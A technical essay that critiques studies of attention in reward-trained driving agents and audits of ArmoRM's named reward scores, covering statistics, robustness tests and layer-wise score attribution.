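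The complete agent had higher resting attention in 16 of the 26 scenarios with enough calm moments to compare. This is weak evidence for a general effect, since a fair coin would come up heads at least 16 times in 26 tosses about one time in six. The reported average gap of 151% leaves out the 10 scenarios where the gap was absent or reversed. It also depends heavily on scenarios with tiny starting values. In s016 the shares were 4.2% and 0.6%, a gap of 564%, although the difference in percentage points is smaller than in s002. The averages over all 50 scenarios, 5.6% and 4.2%, describe the difference more fairly.

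### Reversals

The paper's clearest reversal is in s023, where attention to other road users rises with risk in the complete agent (+0.61) but falls in the minimal agent (−0.39). This difference can't be seen from the two configurations' overall accuracies, which are nearly equal (97.44% and 97.26%).

The paper gives correlations for both agents in four scenarios, which is enough to work through the transform:

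| Scenario | Complete: ρ | Complete: z | Minimal: ρ | Minimal: z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s002 | 0.769 | 1.018 | 0.765 | 1.008 |
| s023 | 0.61 | 0.709 | −0.39 | −0.412 |
| s000 | 0.62 | 0.725 | −0.08 | −0.080 |
| s027 | 0.30 | 0.310 | −0.46 | −0.497 |
| Mean of z | | 0.690 | | 0.005 |
| Converted back to ρ | 0.60 | | 0.00 | |

The minimal agent's average correlation of zero combines one strong positive correlation, two moderate negative ones and one close to zero. An auditor who saw only the average could conclude that the signal is unrelated to risk, and would miss the scenario where it rises with risk and the two where it falls when it should rise.

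These averages are not estimates for driving in general, because the researchers chose three of the four scenarios for their contrast. Without s002, the averages become 0.52 and −0.32, so the result depends almost entirely on which scenarios are included. "Reversal" is also too strong for s000, where −0.08 indicates almost no relationship.

According to the paper, 5 of the 16 scenarios with strong correlations in the complete agent have negative ones in the minimal agent. (The main text defines strong as above 0.3 and the supplement as above 0.5, although s027, one of the supplement's examples, has only 0.30.) This comparison starts from scenarios where the complete agent does well, which makes the minimal agent look worse. The complete agent had negative correlations in five scenarios, and the paper doesn't report how the minimal agent did there. It also doesn't give the minimal agent's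 combined correlation over all 28 of its qualifying scenarios, which would be the natural figure to compare with 0.291.

Even for the minimal agent, the reversals seem to be exceptions to a signal that usually works. Over the same 16 scenarios, its attention to other road users rose from 2.5% at low risk to 4.6% at high risk. The paper puts this increase at 89%, compared with 77% for the complete agent.

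The researchers think that, without the time-to-collision penalty, the agent responds to danger by looking at the road to plan a way around it. This is plausible but untested. A simpler possibility is that the weight on other road users rises with risk, but the weight on something else rises proportionally more, so the share of attention on other road users falls and the correlation is negative. For example, if the raw softmax weights go from 4 for other road users and 96 for everything else to 5 and 145, the share for other road users drops from 4% to 3.3%. The raw scores before the softmax would show whether this happened.

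### Whether the reward caused the reversals

According to the paper, the reward must be responsible because the agents share the same architecture, training data and starting seed (the number that fixes the network's random initial weights). This argument leaves several problems unresolved.

The complete reward adds terms for comfort, speeding and time to collision together. An agent rewarded for comfort might attend to traffic earlier so that it can brake gently, even with no penalty for near misses. Training a fourth agent on the minimal reward plus only the time-to-collision term would isolate that term's effect.

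The rewards may also differ in more than those three terms. Benabdelouahad and colleagues got the basic and minimal agents from Charraut and colleagues and trained the complete agent themselves. The penalty for leaving the route is 0.6 in the March 2025 version of *V-Max*, but Benabdelouahad and colleagues give it as 0.2. If the borrowed agent was trained with the larger penalty, its reward differs from the complete agent's in that penalty as well as in the three missing terms.

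Even with a shared seed, agents with different rewards act differently and collect different experience during training, and small differences can grow. The accuracies are averages over three training runs for each reward, but the attention results come from one trained network for each. Two agents trained with the complete reward but different seeds might disagree about s023 as much as the complete and minimal agents do. Without comparing such agents, it's hard to tell an effect of the reward from ordinary variation between networks.

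The agents also drove different paths, so one may have braked early and avoided a danger that the other faced. The supplement describes the reversals as opposite strategies "on identical inputs", but the main text notes that the two agents' trajectories differ, and so does their experience of risk. Researchers could easily fix this by recording the scenes from one drive and feeding them to both networks. The existing data already include one fair comparison per scenario, because both agents have the same history at the first step after the replayed second.

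Timesteps a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so 80 of them contain much less information than 80 separate scenes. With 80 independent observations, a correlation beyond about ±0.22 would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the 80 timesteps contain only as much information as 10 independent observations, the threshold rises to about ±0.63, and neither −0.39 nor −0.46 would be significant. The same problem affects the paper's claim that 80.6% of the complete agent's correlations are individually significant. The interval around 0.291 is more reliable, provided that it comes from differences between scenarios.

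The basic agent had the highest correlation of all, 0.990, in s002, where its run ended early, after 39 steps, in one of its two crashes. As a car closes in on an obstacle, risk rises, and attention to the obstacle may rise with it. Two quantities that both climb for four seconds will have a correlation near 1 however they are related. The result also shows that an agent can have a nearly perfect danger signal and still crash.

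The complete agent has a similar problem on a larger scale. In the 50 scenarios, it ended 8 drives early by colliding or leaving the road, while the minimal agent ended none early. An agent with 97.44% accuracy would be expected to fail only one or two of 50 drives, so either these scenarios are unusually hard for this agent or the network the researchers examined was less accurate than that figure. The agent that paid more attention to traffic still failed more often here. This makes it risky to treat attention as a measure of safety, though it doesn't prove that the extra attention is useless.

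### Does attention explain what an agent does?

All of this concerns tracking. Whether the agents act on what they attend to is a separate question, which researchers have debated for years, first in work on language.

The dispute took shape when Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested networks that classify text or answer questions about it. They reasoned that if attention explains a decision, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word is deleted, and that changing the attention should change the output. Neither expectation held consistently for recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry information along. On film reviews, the average rank correlation between attention and the effect of deleting a word was about 0.3. In one negative review the network attended mostly to "waste",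 but a different set of attention weights that highlighted "was" gave practically the same prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that attention weights may still explain a prediction even if other weights would give the same answer. They proposed a simple diagnostic network as a further test of whether a model's attention is meaningful. Finding a second route to the same prediction doesn't show that the network wasn't using the first, but it does mean that an attention heat map alone can't show whether it was.

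Attention weights are a somewhat better guide to importance in the driving agents than in Jain and Wallace's recurrent networks. By the time a recurrent network applies attention to a word, its internal state for that word already contains information from the rest of the sentence. Jain and Wallace found much closer agreement in simpler networks that process each word separately. On film reviews, the correlation between attention and gradient-based importance was around 0.65 for these networks and about 0.37 for recurrent ones. The attention weights in the driving study also apply to tokens before the network has mixed them together. However, a weight only determines how much of a token's content the network lets through, so a token can have a large weight and still have no effect on the steering or brakes.

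Benabdelouahad and colleagues say they avoid this dispute by claiming only that the reward shapes how attention is distributed. They accept that attention may not reflect the causal path from input to action. This narrower claim is reasonable for the route shares, subject to the doubts about single networks. But they also recommend attention analysis as a practical way to check that a reward makes an agent monitor the right things. An auditor who used it that way would be relying on the stronger claim that attention does reflect the causal path, because an agent that attends to a pedestrian but doesn't use that information when it acts isn't monitoring the pedestrian in any useful sense.

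Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, ran the missing test on a different driving network, PlanT 2.0, which learned by imitating a rule-based driver. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they removed one object at a time and measured how much the planned speed or path changed. They called an object relevant if removing it changed the speed by more than 2 m/s or the path by more than 1.5 m on average. These thresholds exclude nearly all the variation caused by listing the same objects in a different order. They then tried to identify the relevant objects from attention alone.

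On a straight road with one lane in each direction and one relevant object, the best method found the object 98.3% of the time. With two relevant objects on a multi-lane road, it found only 48.6% of them. It also raised many false alarms. Even at a stricter setting, when it picked out a single object on the single-lane road, the choice was right only 27.9% of the time. In one intersection scene, the network's attention was on the car directly ahead, which was leaving the junction, and the method missed another car about to cross the agent's path. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that the network learned to attend to the car in front because the driver it imitated sets its speed by that car.

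The thresholds probably make attention look somewhat worse than it is, since an object that changes the planned speed by 1.5 m/s counts as irrelevant. The results also don't transfer directly to the agents in the reward study, which learned by trial and error and use a different network. But they show how attention can correlate with danger without reliably indicating what the car responds to. A network that always attends to the car in front will appear to track risk until a hazard comes from the side, and a danger signal that only detects brake lights would have the same flaw.

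Earlier driving studies were more favourable to attention but tested it less directly. According to Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, one study gave a rule-based driver only the object with the most attention and checked whether the driver avoided collisions. Another compared attention with human judgements of which objects were critical for safety. Both tests can show that objects receiving high attention matter for safe driving, but not that they affect the network's own plan.

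Removing objects has its difficulties too. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) edited single objects out of camera images from 210 street scenes and measured how far this shifted the path planned by Alpamayo 1, another driving model. The average results made sense, with traffic lights affecting the path more than cars and red lights more than green ones. Individual results were much less stable. The model's planning is partly random, and only about 40% of the objects ranked in the top three stayed there across three runs with different random seeds. In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket. The setup may have caused some of the instability, since the researchers blanked out every camera except the front one and gave the model a single still image.

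Their scenes also illustrate a general weakness of removing one object at a time. If a pedestrian on a crossing and two red lights are each enough to make a car stop, it will still stop when any one of them is removed, so each will look unimportant. Removing groups of objects together would help find these cases.

Such a test would be easier for the agents in the reward study than for Alpamayo 1, because each road user is five tokens in a list and no image needs editing. Researchers could take the most dangerous moments of s023, delete the nearest car, and measure how much each agent's braking changes. They could also delete several distant cars, one at a time, to establish what counts as a small change. If the minimal agent reacts as strongly as the complete one, its falling attention share doesn't mean that it has stopped responding to danger. If it hardly reacts, the reversal reveals a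 safety problem that the accuracy figures don't show.

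## Whether ArmoRM's nineteen named scores measure what their names say

The driving agents had no output for danger, so the researchers had to choose attention as the signal. ArmoRM, the reward model with nineteen named scores, has a safety score, its eleventh, called "beavertails-is_safe" after the dataset of safe and unsafe answers that its developers used to train it. The name describes what the developers trained the score to predict, but that training doesn't guarantee that the score tracks safety on other text.

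### How ArmoRM turns an answer into one number

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM so that people could see why a reward model prefers one answer to another. They started with a version of Llama-3 8B, a language model from Meta, that four of them had already helped to train to predict which of two answers people prefer. ArmoRM runs the prompt and the answer through this network and takes the internal state h at the last token (here a word or part of a word). The state is a list of 4,096 numbers, and a single linear layer turns it into all nineteen scores:

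s_k = w_k · h, for k = 1, …, 19

Wang and colleagues froze the network and trained only each score's weights w_k, using ordinary linear regression on existing ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

The ratings came from eight datasets, which covered different qualities and used different judges. Two hundred annotators in the United States supplied HelpSteer's ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's ratings of honesty and truthfulness, so ArmoRM's honesty score predicts the rating GPT-4 would give. The safety score comes from 30,000 BeaverTails examples, each marked safe or unsafe.

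A second small network, the gating network, takes only the prompt as input and assigns each score a non-negative weight g_k, with the weights adding up to 1. This is meant to make safety count heavily when a prompt could lead to a dangerous answer, and much less when a user wants help with a maths problem.

Most of the scores turned out to be strongly correlated with the verbosity score, so Wang and colleagues subtract some of it from each score before adding them up:

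s_k′ = s_k − λ_k s_verbosity

R = g_1 s_1′ + … + g_19 s_19′

They chose each λ_k so that the corrected score had zero rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback, but the two may still be correlated on other data. Finally, they trained the gating network on ten sets of preference pairs (a prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer) so that the chosen answer would tend to get the higher total R.

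### Why a good total doesn't validate the parts

RewardBench is a standard test of how often a reward model's total score favors the better of two answers. It doesn't test ArmoRM's nineteen named scores separately. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, while the model that supplied its network scored 83.6 and a reward model with over forty times as many parameters scored 89.3.

We can't tell from ArmoRM's total score whether each named score measures what its name says. If someone swapped the labels on the safety and code-style scores, every total would stay the same, and so would the RewardBench result. The total can also be right when the safety score is wrong. Suppose the safety score is 0.1 higher for a dangerous answer than for a safe one, the honesty score is 0.3 lower, and each has a weight of 0.5. The total is still 0.1 higher for the safe answer.

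The gating network's training also does nothing to favor scores whose names suit the prompt, because it rewards only correct totals. The model card, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model (ArmoRM)*, gives the example of a request for synonyms of "beautiful". Code complexity gets the largest coefficient, 0.199, although the request has nothing to do with code. The next largest in magnitude are verbosity at −0.109 (the verbosity correction makes negative coefficients possible) and instruction following at 0.079. The card also compares five of the scores with human ratings of one answer. The human ratings were 3, 3, 4, 2 and 2, and ArmoRM predicted about 2.8, 2.9, 3.5, 1.4 and 1.3. This is the right kind of comparison, but it covers only one answer and none of the safety scores.

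The names matter when someone uses a score by itself. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) built training preferences by mixing pairs of ArmoRM's scores, such as honesty, verbosity and safety. It then evaluated the trained language models on five individual scores, three of which were not used in training, to test them on new preferences. But if ArmoRM's scores overlap heavily, a new score may nearly duplicate one used in training.

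### An unreviewed audit

In 2026 a researcher submitted an audit of the nineteen scores to LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers often publish. The audit is unreviewed, and the site's automated moderation rejected it, citing a rule against text written or edited by a language model. Its measurements should count as provisional, though the rejection doesn't mean they are wrong.

The audit also reports results for scores called harmlessness, engagement, relevance and depth, none of which appear in the model card's list of nineteen. The author may have renamed some outputs or attached the wrong names to them. The results for verbosity and complexity, described below, suggest that those two labels are right, but the safety label is less certain. Comparing the order of the names in the audit's code with the model card would show whether the labels are correct. Until someone does this,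 we can only assume that "safety" in the audit's results means beavertails-is_safe.

### How perpendicular weights produce correlated scores

The author first checked whether the scores are distinct, using 1,600 answers from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. Of the 171 pairs of scores, 25 had rank correlations above 0.7. Safety and honesty correlated at 0.863, and helpfulness and correctness at 0.943.

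Some overlap is expected because a correct answer is usually more helpful than a wrong one. Wang and colleagues also knowingly kept similar objectives separate, such as HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's truthfulness, because different judges had rated them by different rules. To tell whether 0.943 is too high, an auditor would need to compare it with the correlation between people's own ratings of helpfulness and correctness. If that correlation is around 0.9, the scores are reproducing a real association, but if it is 0.5, ArmoRM has merged two qualities that people can tell apart.

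Next, the author tested whether the scores correlate because their weights are similar, which would make them nearly the same calculation. The weight vectors were almost perpendicular, and differences in their overlap explained only 28% of the variation in the correlations.

Perpendicular weights and correlated scores are compatible, because the covariance of two linear scores also depends on the state:

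cov(s_i, s_j) = w_iᵀ S w_j

S is the covariance matrix of h, which describes how the numbers in the state vary together across answers. Suppose the state has only two numbers, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Then S has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). Let the weights be the perpendicular vectors w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (0, 1). Multiplying S by w_2 gives (0.8, 1), and the dot product of w_1 with that is 0.8, which is the covariance of the two scores. Both scores have variance 1, so their correlation is also 0.8, the same as the correlation between the two numbers they copy.

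Two scores can also be uncorrelated when their weights are far from perpendicular. If w_2 is (−0.8, 1), then S w_2 is (0, 0.36) and the covariance is 0, although the cosine of the angle between the weights is about −0.62. The angle between two scores' weights is therefore weak evidence of whether the scores are distinct. Nearly perpendicular weights are also unsurprising, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64 in magnitude.

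The author attributes the correlated states to Llama's original training on text rather than to reward-model training. The audit doesn't test this, and there's good reason to doubt it, because the frozen network had already been trained to predict people's preferences. That training could well have made everything people like about an answer vary together in the state. S also depends on which answers are used. If the rude answers in a collection are also the inaccurate ones, politeness and accuracy will correlate in any competent model. Computing S for the original Llama on the same 1,600 answers would show how much the preference training added.

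### A probe that could hardly fail

The author also trained a linear probe for each score to predict from the final state whether an answer scored above or below the median. Accuracy ranged from 0.738 to 0.923, with 0.877 for safety. The author concluded the model had learned something real for every score.

This result is nearly guaranteed. An answer's safety score is above the median m exactly when w · h is greater than m, and a linear probe learns rules of this kind. A perfect probe therefore exists before any training, and would exist even if w were a list of random numbers. The accuracies are probably below 100% because the author first compressed the 4,096 numbers to 50, which kept 79.8% of the variance.

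The author acknowledges that the probes concern the scores, not the concepts behind their names. Testing whether the state contains information about harm would require labels from outside the model, such as human harm ratings.

### Three datasets, three verdicts

The most informative part of the audit compares each score with human choices. A score's accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the chosen answer had the higher score. Guessing would give 0.5. A score passed if its accuracy was at least 0.65, its average gap between chosen and rejected answers was clearly positive, and the result was statistically significant.

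On 800 pairs from hh-rlhf, only readability passed out of the 19 scores, and the safety score had an accuracy of 0.520. On RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, 17 scores passed and safety accuracy rose to 0.851. On 799 pairs from HelpSteer2, a later dataset from Nvidia, which also made HelpSteer, 18 passed. The author concludes that the scores work, and that hh-rlhf doesn't show this because its chosen and rejected answers differ in many ways at once.

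Which hh-rlhf pairs the author used matters because annotators picked the more helpful answer in one part of the dataset and the less harmful one in another. The author took the first 800 pairs of the training data and describes them as a mixture. In the public release, however, the harmlessness pairs appear to come first, and there are more than 40,000 of them, so the first 800 probably contain no helpfulness pairs. The audit's results also suggest this. It gives 0.520 for safety and 0.525 for "harmlessness" on the supposedly mixed pairs, and gives the same figures when it discusses pairs chosen for harmlessness. Printing the source of each pair would show whether the sample is mixed.

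If all 800 pairs are harmlessness pairs, two of the audit's conclusions change. The helpfulness score's accuracy of 0.429 is no longer a failure. The less harmful answer to a dangerous request is often the less helpful one, so a good helpfulness score should often be higher for the answer that annotators rejected. The safety result becomes more worrying, because annotators judged every pair by harm and the safety score did barely better than chance, with a margin of error of about 0.035 either way for 800 pairs.

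The pairs may be hard for any reward model, since many contain two answers that are about equally harmful. Testing ArmoRM's total R on the same 800 pairs would show how hard they are. If the total reached 0.70, for example, the scores together would contain information that the safety score alone lacks. The test also used the raw scores, before the verbosity correction. The raw verbosity score had an accuracy of 0.390, so annotators usually chose the answer with the lower verbosity score. Any score that rises with verbosity would therefore tend to be higher for the answer they rejected. Repeating the test with the corrected scores would be easy and might change several verdicts.

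### What 0.851 says about the safety score

Most of RewardBench isn't about safety, so an accuracy of 0.851 over the whole benchmark is an odd thing to want from a safety score. The audit's breakdown is more useful:

| Subset of RewardBench | Pairs | Accuracy of the safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive requests | 100 | 0.950 |
| Dangerous requests | 100 | 0.870 |
| Requests a model should refuse (XSTest) | 154 | 0.864 |
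| Requests a model should not answer (Do-Not-Answer) | 136 | 0.603 |
| Maths solutions | 447 | 0.810 |
| Misleading instruction-following pairs | 92 | 0.500 |

The safety score's accuracy over the 490 pairs in the first four rows is 0.810, the same as its accuracy on maths solutions, where safety shouldn't matter. The score seems to respond largely to the general quality of an answer, or to something else that good answers share. The maths result is evidence that the score isn't specific to safety, but an auditor who looked only for high accuracy would count it in the score's favour.

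Even the high accuracies on offensive and dangerous requests may come from recognizing the wording of refusals. If the better answer in these pairs is usually a refusal, a score that responds to apologies and phrases such as "I can't help with that" will do well whether or not it measures safety. An auditor could test for this with pairs in which the request is harmless and the refusal is the worse answer.

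### Pairs that vary one attribute

HelpSteer2 allows a much cleaner test, because people rated each answer separately on five attributes, from 0 to 4. The author looked for two answers to the same prompt whose ratings differed by at least 2 on one attribute and by no more than 1 on each of the others. Four constructed answers show how the rule works:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
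|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A and B form a verbosity pair because their verbosity ratings differ by 2 and no other rating differs by more than 1. The rule excludes A and C because their helpfulness and correctness ratings both differ by 2. A and D qualify as a helpfulness pair even though A is rated higher on all five attributes, so the rule only roughly isolates an attribute.

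The audit gives these accuracies for the five scores that HelpSteer2 covers:

| Pairs | Verbosity | Complexity | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 0.390 | 0.380 | 0.429 | 0.445 | 0.469 |
| HelpSteer2, overall pairs | 0.578 | 0.605 | 0.652 | 0.643 | 0.637 |
| HelpSteer2, pairs that vary the attribute named above | 0.950 | 0.857 | 0.670 | 0.645 | 0.671 |

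The verbosity score's accuracy rises from 0.390 on hh-rlhf to 0.950 on the verbosity pairs, but the two datasets define the correct answer differently. In hh-rlhf, it is the answer annotators preferred. In the verbosity pairs, it is the answer people rated as more verbose. Even a perfect verbosity detector would have an accuracy of 0.390 on hh-rlhf if annotators preferred the less verbose answer 61% of the time. Human preference is therefore the wrong reference measure for verbosity, and the 0.390 is not evidence against the score. The 0.950 is good evidence that the score tracks verbosity.

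The helpfulness score does less well, with an accuracy of 0.670 on 200 pairs that vary helpfulness. On the same pairs, the safety, harmlessness and instruction-following scores each reached 0.710, and the engagement score reached 0.720. A gap of 0.04 is only eight pairs, too few to show that the helpfulness score is worse than the others. But the result suggests that the safety score predicts helpfulness about as well as the helpfulness score does. Pairs like A and D may account for some of this. An auditor could require exact matches on the other four attributes, or fit each score to all five ratings at once and see which ratings it depends on.

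The author treats HelpSteer2 as independent of ArmoRM's training. Its answers are new, but the original HelpSteer supplied the training ratings for these same five scores, so those five had an advantage that most of the nineteen lacked. A larger limitation is that HelpSteer2 has no safety ratings, so the audit's best method was never applied to the safety score. Applying it would require pairs of answers that people rate as equally helpful, correct and verbose but not equally harmful. Such pairs could be made by replacing the one dangerous step in a detailed answer with a harmless step of the same length.

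### The pass mark

The threshold of 0.65 is a choice, and the audit doesn't apply it consistently. On HelpSteer2's overall pairs, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity all fall below 0.65, yet the audit counts only readability as a failure. Under the stated rule, at most 14 of the 19 scores pass, not 18.

The count of 18 would make sense if a score passed just by beating chance significantly, which takes an accuracy of about 0.535 with 800 pairs. But by that rule, at least four scores would pass on hh-rlhf instead of one: readability, depth (0.613), truthfulness (0.599) and honesty (0.568). Part of the contrast between 1 and 18 therefore comes from a change in the rule.

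Under a single pass mark, accuracies of 0.50 and 0.38 also count as the same kind of failure. But 0.38 on 800 pairs is a reliable relationship in the opposite direction, which an auditor should want to explain.

### Rewording the inputs

Peer-reviewed evidence about ArmoRM comes from a different kind of test. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, examined 26 reward models by changing the wording or format of preference pairs and measuring how much each model's confidence dropped. They define confidence as

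1 / (1 + e^−(R_chosen − R_rejected))

so it is 0.5 when the two answers get equal totals and approaches 1 as the chosen answer pulls ahead. ArmoRM's confidence stays close to 0.5, because the gap between its totals is typically only 0.02 to 0.10, according to *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models. To compare models on different scales, Zang and colleagues divide the average drop in confidence by the standard deviation of the drops. They call this the effect size.

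They test for significance by flipping signs. If a change in wording has no systematic effect, each pair's confidence is as likely to rise as to fall. The researchers therefore flip the signs of the differences at random many times and count how often the resulting statistic is at least as large as the real one. If this happens c times in B attempts, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). This method doesn't require the differences to follow a bell curve, and Zang and colleagues show that the differences often don't.

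Five of the ten changes add noise to the prompt, such as typing errors, odd spacing, or an irrelevant username or web link. None of these significantly lowered ArmoRM's confidence on chat questions. The other five rewrite the answers. Replacing words with synonyms and translating the answers both lowered confidence, with highly significant effect sizes of 0.350 and 0.500. Lengthening the answers, adding formatting, or translating and formatting them together did not significantly lower it.

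The confidence of ArmoRM's parent model dropped sharply when the researchers added a username (0.502) or a web link (0.466) to the prompt. ArmoRM uses the same frozen network, so its greater stability presumably comes from the nineteen scores, the verbosity correction and the gating that Wang and colleagues added. Synonyms and translation affected the two models about equally.

Zang and colleagues suggest that reward models may rely more on surface wording than on meaning. This is plausible, but a synonym can make a sentence worse, and an answer in a language the user didn't choose may be less useful. Some loss of confidence could therefore be correct, and human ratings of the rewritten answers would show how much. Lengthening the answers raised ArmoRM's confidence (an effect size of −0.216), which may indicate a length bias, but the test only detects drops. The paper may also contain a copying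 error. In its table of checks for a normal distribution, four of ArmoRM's five figures for rewritten answers are identical to those of another model, Qwen3-8B, although the two models' effect sizes differ.

This fragility seems to carry over into training. Zang and colleagues took five robust reward models and five fragile ones, and used each to train one language model on clean data and another on altered data. GPT-5 then judged which of the two gave better answers. The more fragile the reward model, the worse the language model trained on altered data did against the one trained on clean data, with a rank correlation of −0.881. Choosing models from the two extremes tends to inflate a correlation, and ten is a small sample, but the direction of the effect is probably real.

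None of this tests the safety score itself, since Zang and colleagues measured total scores. An auditor could easily adapt the method by rewording pairs that differ in harm and checking whether the gap in the safety score remains. This would be worth doing because, across the 26 models, confidence was much more fragile on chat and safety questions than on maths and code.

### False alarms from testing many objectives

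An audit of many objectives runs many tests, and some will come out significant by luck. Suppose that none of the nineteen scores has any real relationship with its reference measure. If the tests are independent and each uses the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.62

Because ArmoRM's scores are correlated, the chance of at least one false alarm is probably lower than it would be if the nineteen tests were independent, but false alarms will tend to occur together. If the safety score looks significant by luck, the honesty score probably will too, and the two results may seem to confirm each other. At a 0.05 significance threshold, the expected number of false alarms is 19 × 0.05 = 0.95 whether or not the tests are independent.

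Chance is very unlikely to explain the LessWrong audit's main results. A score unrelated to people's choices would almost never reach 0.711 on 800 pairs, as readability did. Chance findings are more likely in the breakdowns. Testing all nineteen scores on each of RewardBench's 23 subsets would mean 437 tests, and chance alone would produce about 22 false positives at the 5% significance level.

The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of nineteen scores needs a p-value of at most about 0.0026. This keeps false alarms rare but misses many real problems, which makes it a poor choice for a safety audit. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged results. The auditor sorts L p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05 × k/L, and flags the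 first k. With p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure flags three results. Dividing 5% by the five tests would set a limit of 0.01 for each and flag only one.

Zang and colleagues adapted this procedure to their two groups of changes, noisy prompts and rewritten answers, and their version loosens the limits where real effects seem to be common. Applying all ten of their changes to each of ArmoRM's nineteen scores would take 190 tests, which without correction would produce between nine and ten false alarms on average. An auditor who mainly cares about safety can avoid most of the problem by choosing the safety score and its test before looking at any results, and treating findings from the other eighteen scores as leads to check on new data.

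## Where a reward model computes its score, and which parts matter

ArmoRM's safety score might come from parts of the network that detect dangerous content, or from parts that detect the wording of a refusal. One way to find out is to trace the score back through the network, and the *reward-lens* library collects tools for doing this. Its developer, Mohammed Nadaf, tried them on ArmoRM and on Skywork-Reward, a reward model with a single score. Both are built on versions of Llama with 32 layers and internal states of 4,096 numbers.

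### Splitting a score into 65 contributions

Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, and the MLP (a small feed-forward network) processes each token separately. Neither part overwrites the internal state. Each adds its output to what is already there, so the state at the end is a sum:

h = e + (a_0 + m_0) + (a_1 + m_1) + … + (a_31 + m_31)

Here e is the embedding, the state that enters the first layer, and a_ℓ and m_ℓ are the attention and MLP outputs of layer ℓ. All of them refer to the last token, the only one the head reads. A linear head computes r = w · h + b, and multiplying out the sum gives

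r = w · e + (w · a_0 + w · m_0) + … + (w · a_31 + w · m_31) + b

The score is therefore a constant plus 65 contributions, one from the embedding and two from each layer, and splitting it this way is the simplest form of attribution.

Llama normalises the final state before passing it to the head. It divides every number by σ, the root mean square of the state's 4,096 numbers, and multiplies each by a fixed learned factor. The fixed factors can be merged into w. σ varies between answers but is a single known number for each one, so dividing every contribution by σ keeps the split exact. Nadaf leaves this division out and calls the inconsistency small. He also writes that the contributions add up to the model's own reward to floating-point precision, which generally won't be true without the division. Comparing the sum of the 65 terms with the model's reward for a few answers would show whether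 the software includes the division.

### Where a preference forms

The same idea shows how the score develops through the network. Nadaf's "Reward Lens" applies the head's weights to the state after each layer, as if the network ended there. For a pair of answers, the auditor subtracts the rejected answer's value from the preferred answer's. A constructed network with four layers shows the calculation:

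| Source | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Difference | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Layer 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Layer 3 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Layer 4 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

Nadaf defines a preference as formed at the first layer where the running total reaches half its final value and has the same sign as that value. Half of 4 is 2, so here the preference forms at layer 3, a depth of 0.75.

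The lens detects a preference only once it lies along w. An early layer might already separate safe answers from dangerous ones along some other direction, which later layers convert into w. A linear probe trained at each layer could detect this separation.

### ArmoRM's nineteen directions and their average

Each of ArmoRM's named scores is a linear function of the same final state, so the same steps work for all of them. Replacing w with the safety score's weights splits that score into 65 contributions and shows where a preference for the safer answer forms. One run per answer supplies all the states, so covering the other eighteen scores takes only some extra multiplication. The library can return the full 19 × 4,096 matrix of weights.

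In the published comparison, Nadaf used the average of ArmoRM's nineteen weight vectors as w, according to the appendix. His "safety" results for ArmoRM therefore come from measuring RewardBench's safety questions along that average direction and don't describe ArmoRM's safety score.

The average could be far from the safety direction, because the LessWrong audit found the nineteen vectors almost perpendicular to one another. If they were exactly perpendicular and equally long, their average would be at an angle of about 77° to each of them (a cosine of 1/√19 ≈ 0.23).

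The average also omits the gating weights and the verbosity correction. Nadaf's reason is that the gate depends on the prompt, so no single direction is right for every input. But the two answers in a pair share a prompt, and so they share the gating weights. For each pair there is an exact direction:

W = g_1 (w_1 − λ_1 w_verbosity) + … + g_19 (w_19 − λ_19 w_verbosity)

The two total scores differ by W · (h_A − h_B), where h_A and h_B are the normalised states. An auditor could compute W separately for each prompt and apply the lens to ArmoRM's real total.

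### Skywork and ArmoRM on 695 pairs

Nadaf ran the lens on about 695 RewardBench pairs per model, 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity. The table gives the average depth at which the preference formed, with its standard deviation, and the average size of the final score gap between the two answers. The two models score on different scales, so their gaps aren't comparable.

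| Category of pairs | Skywork depth | Skywork gap | ArmoRM depth | ArmoRM gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |

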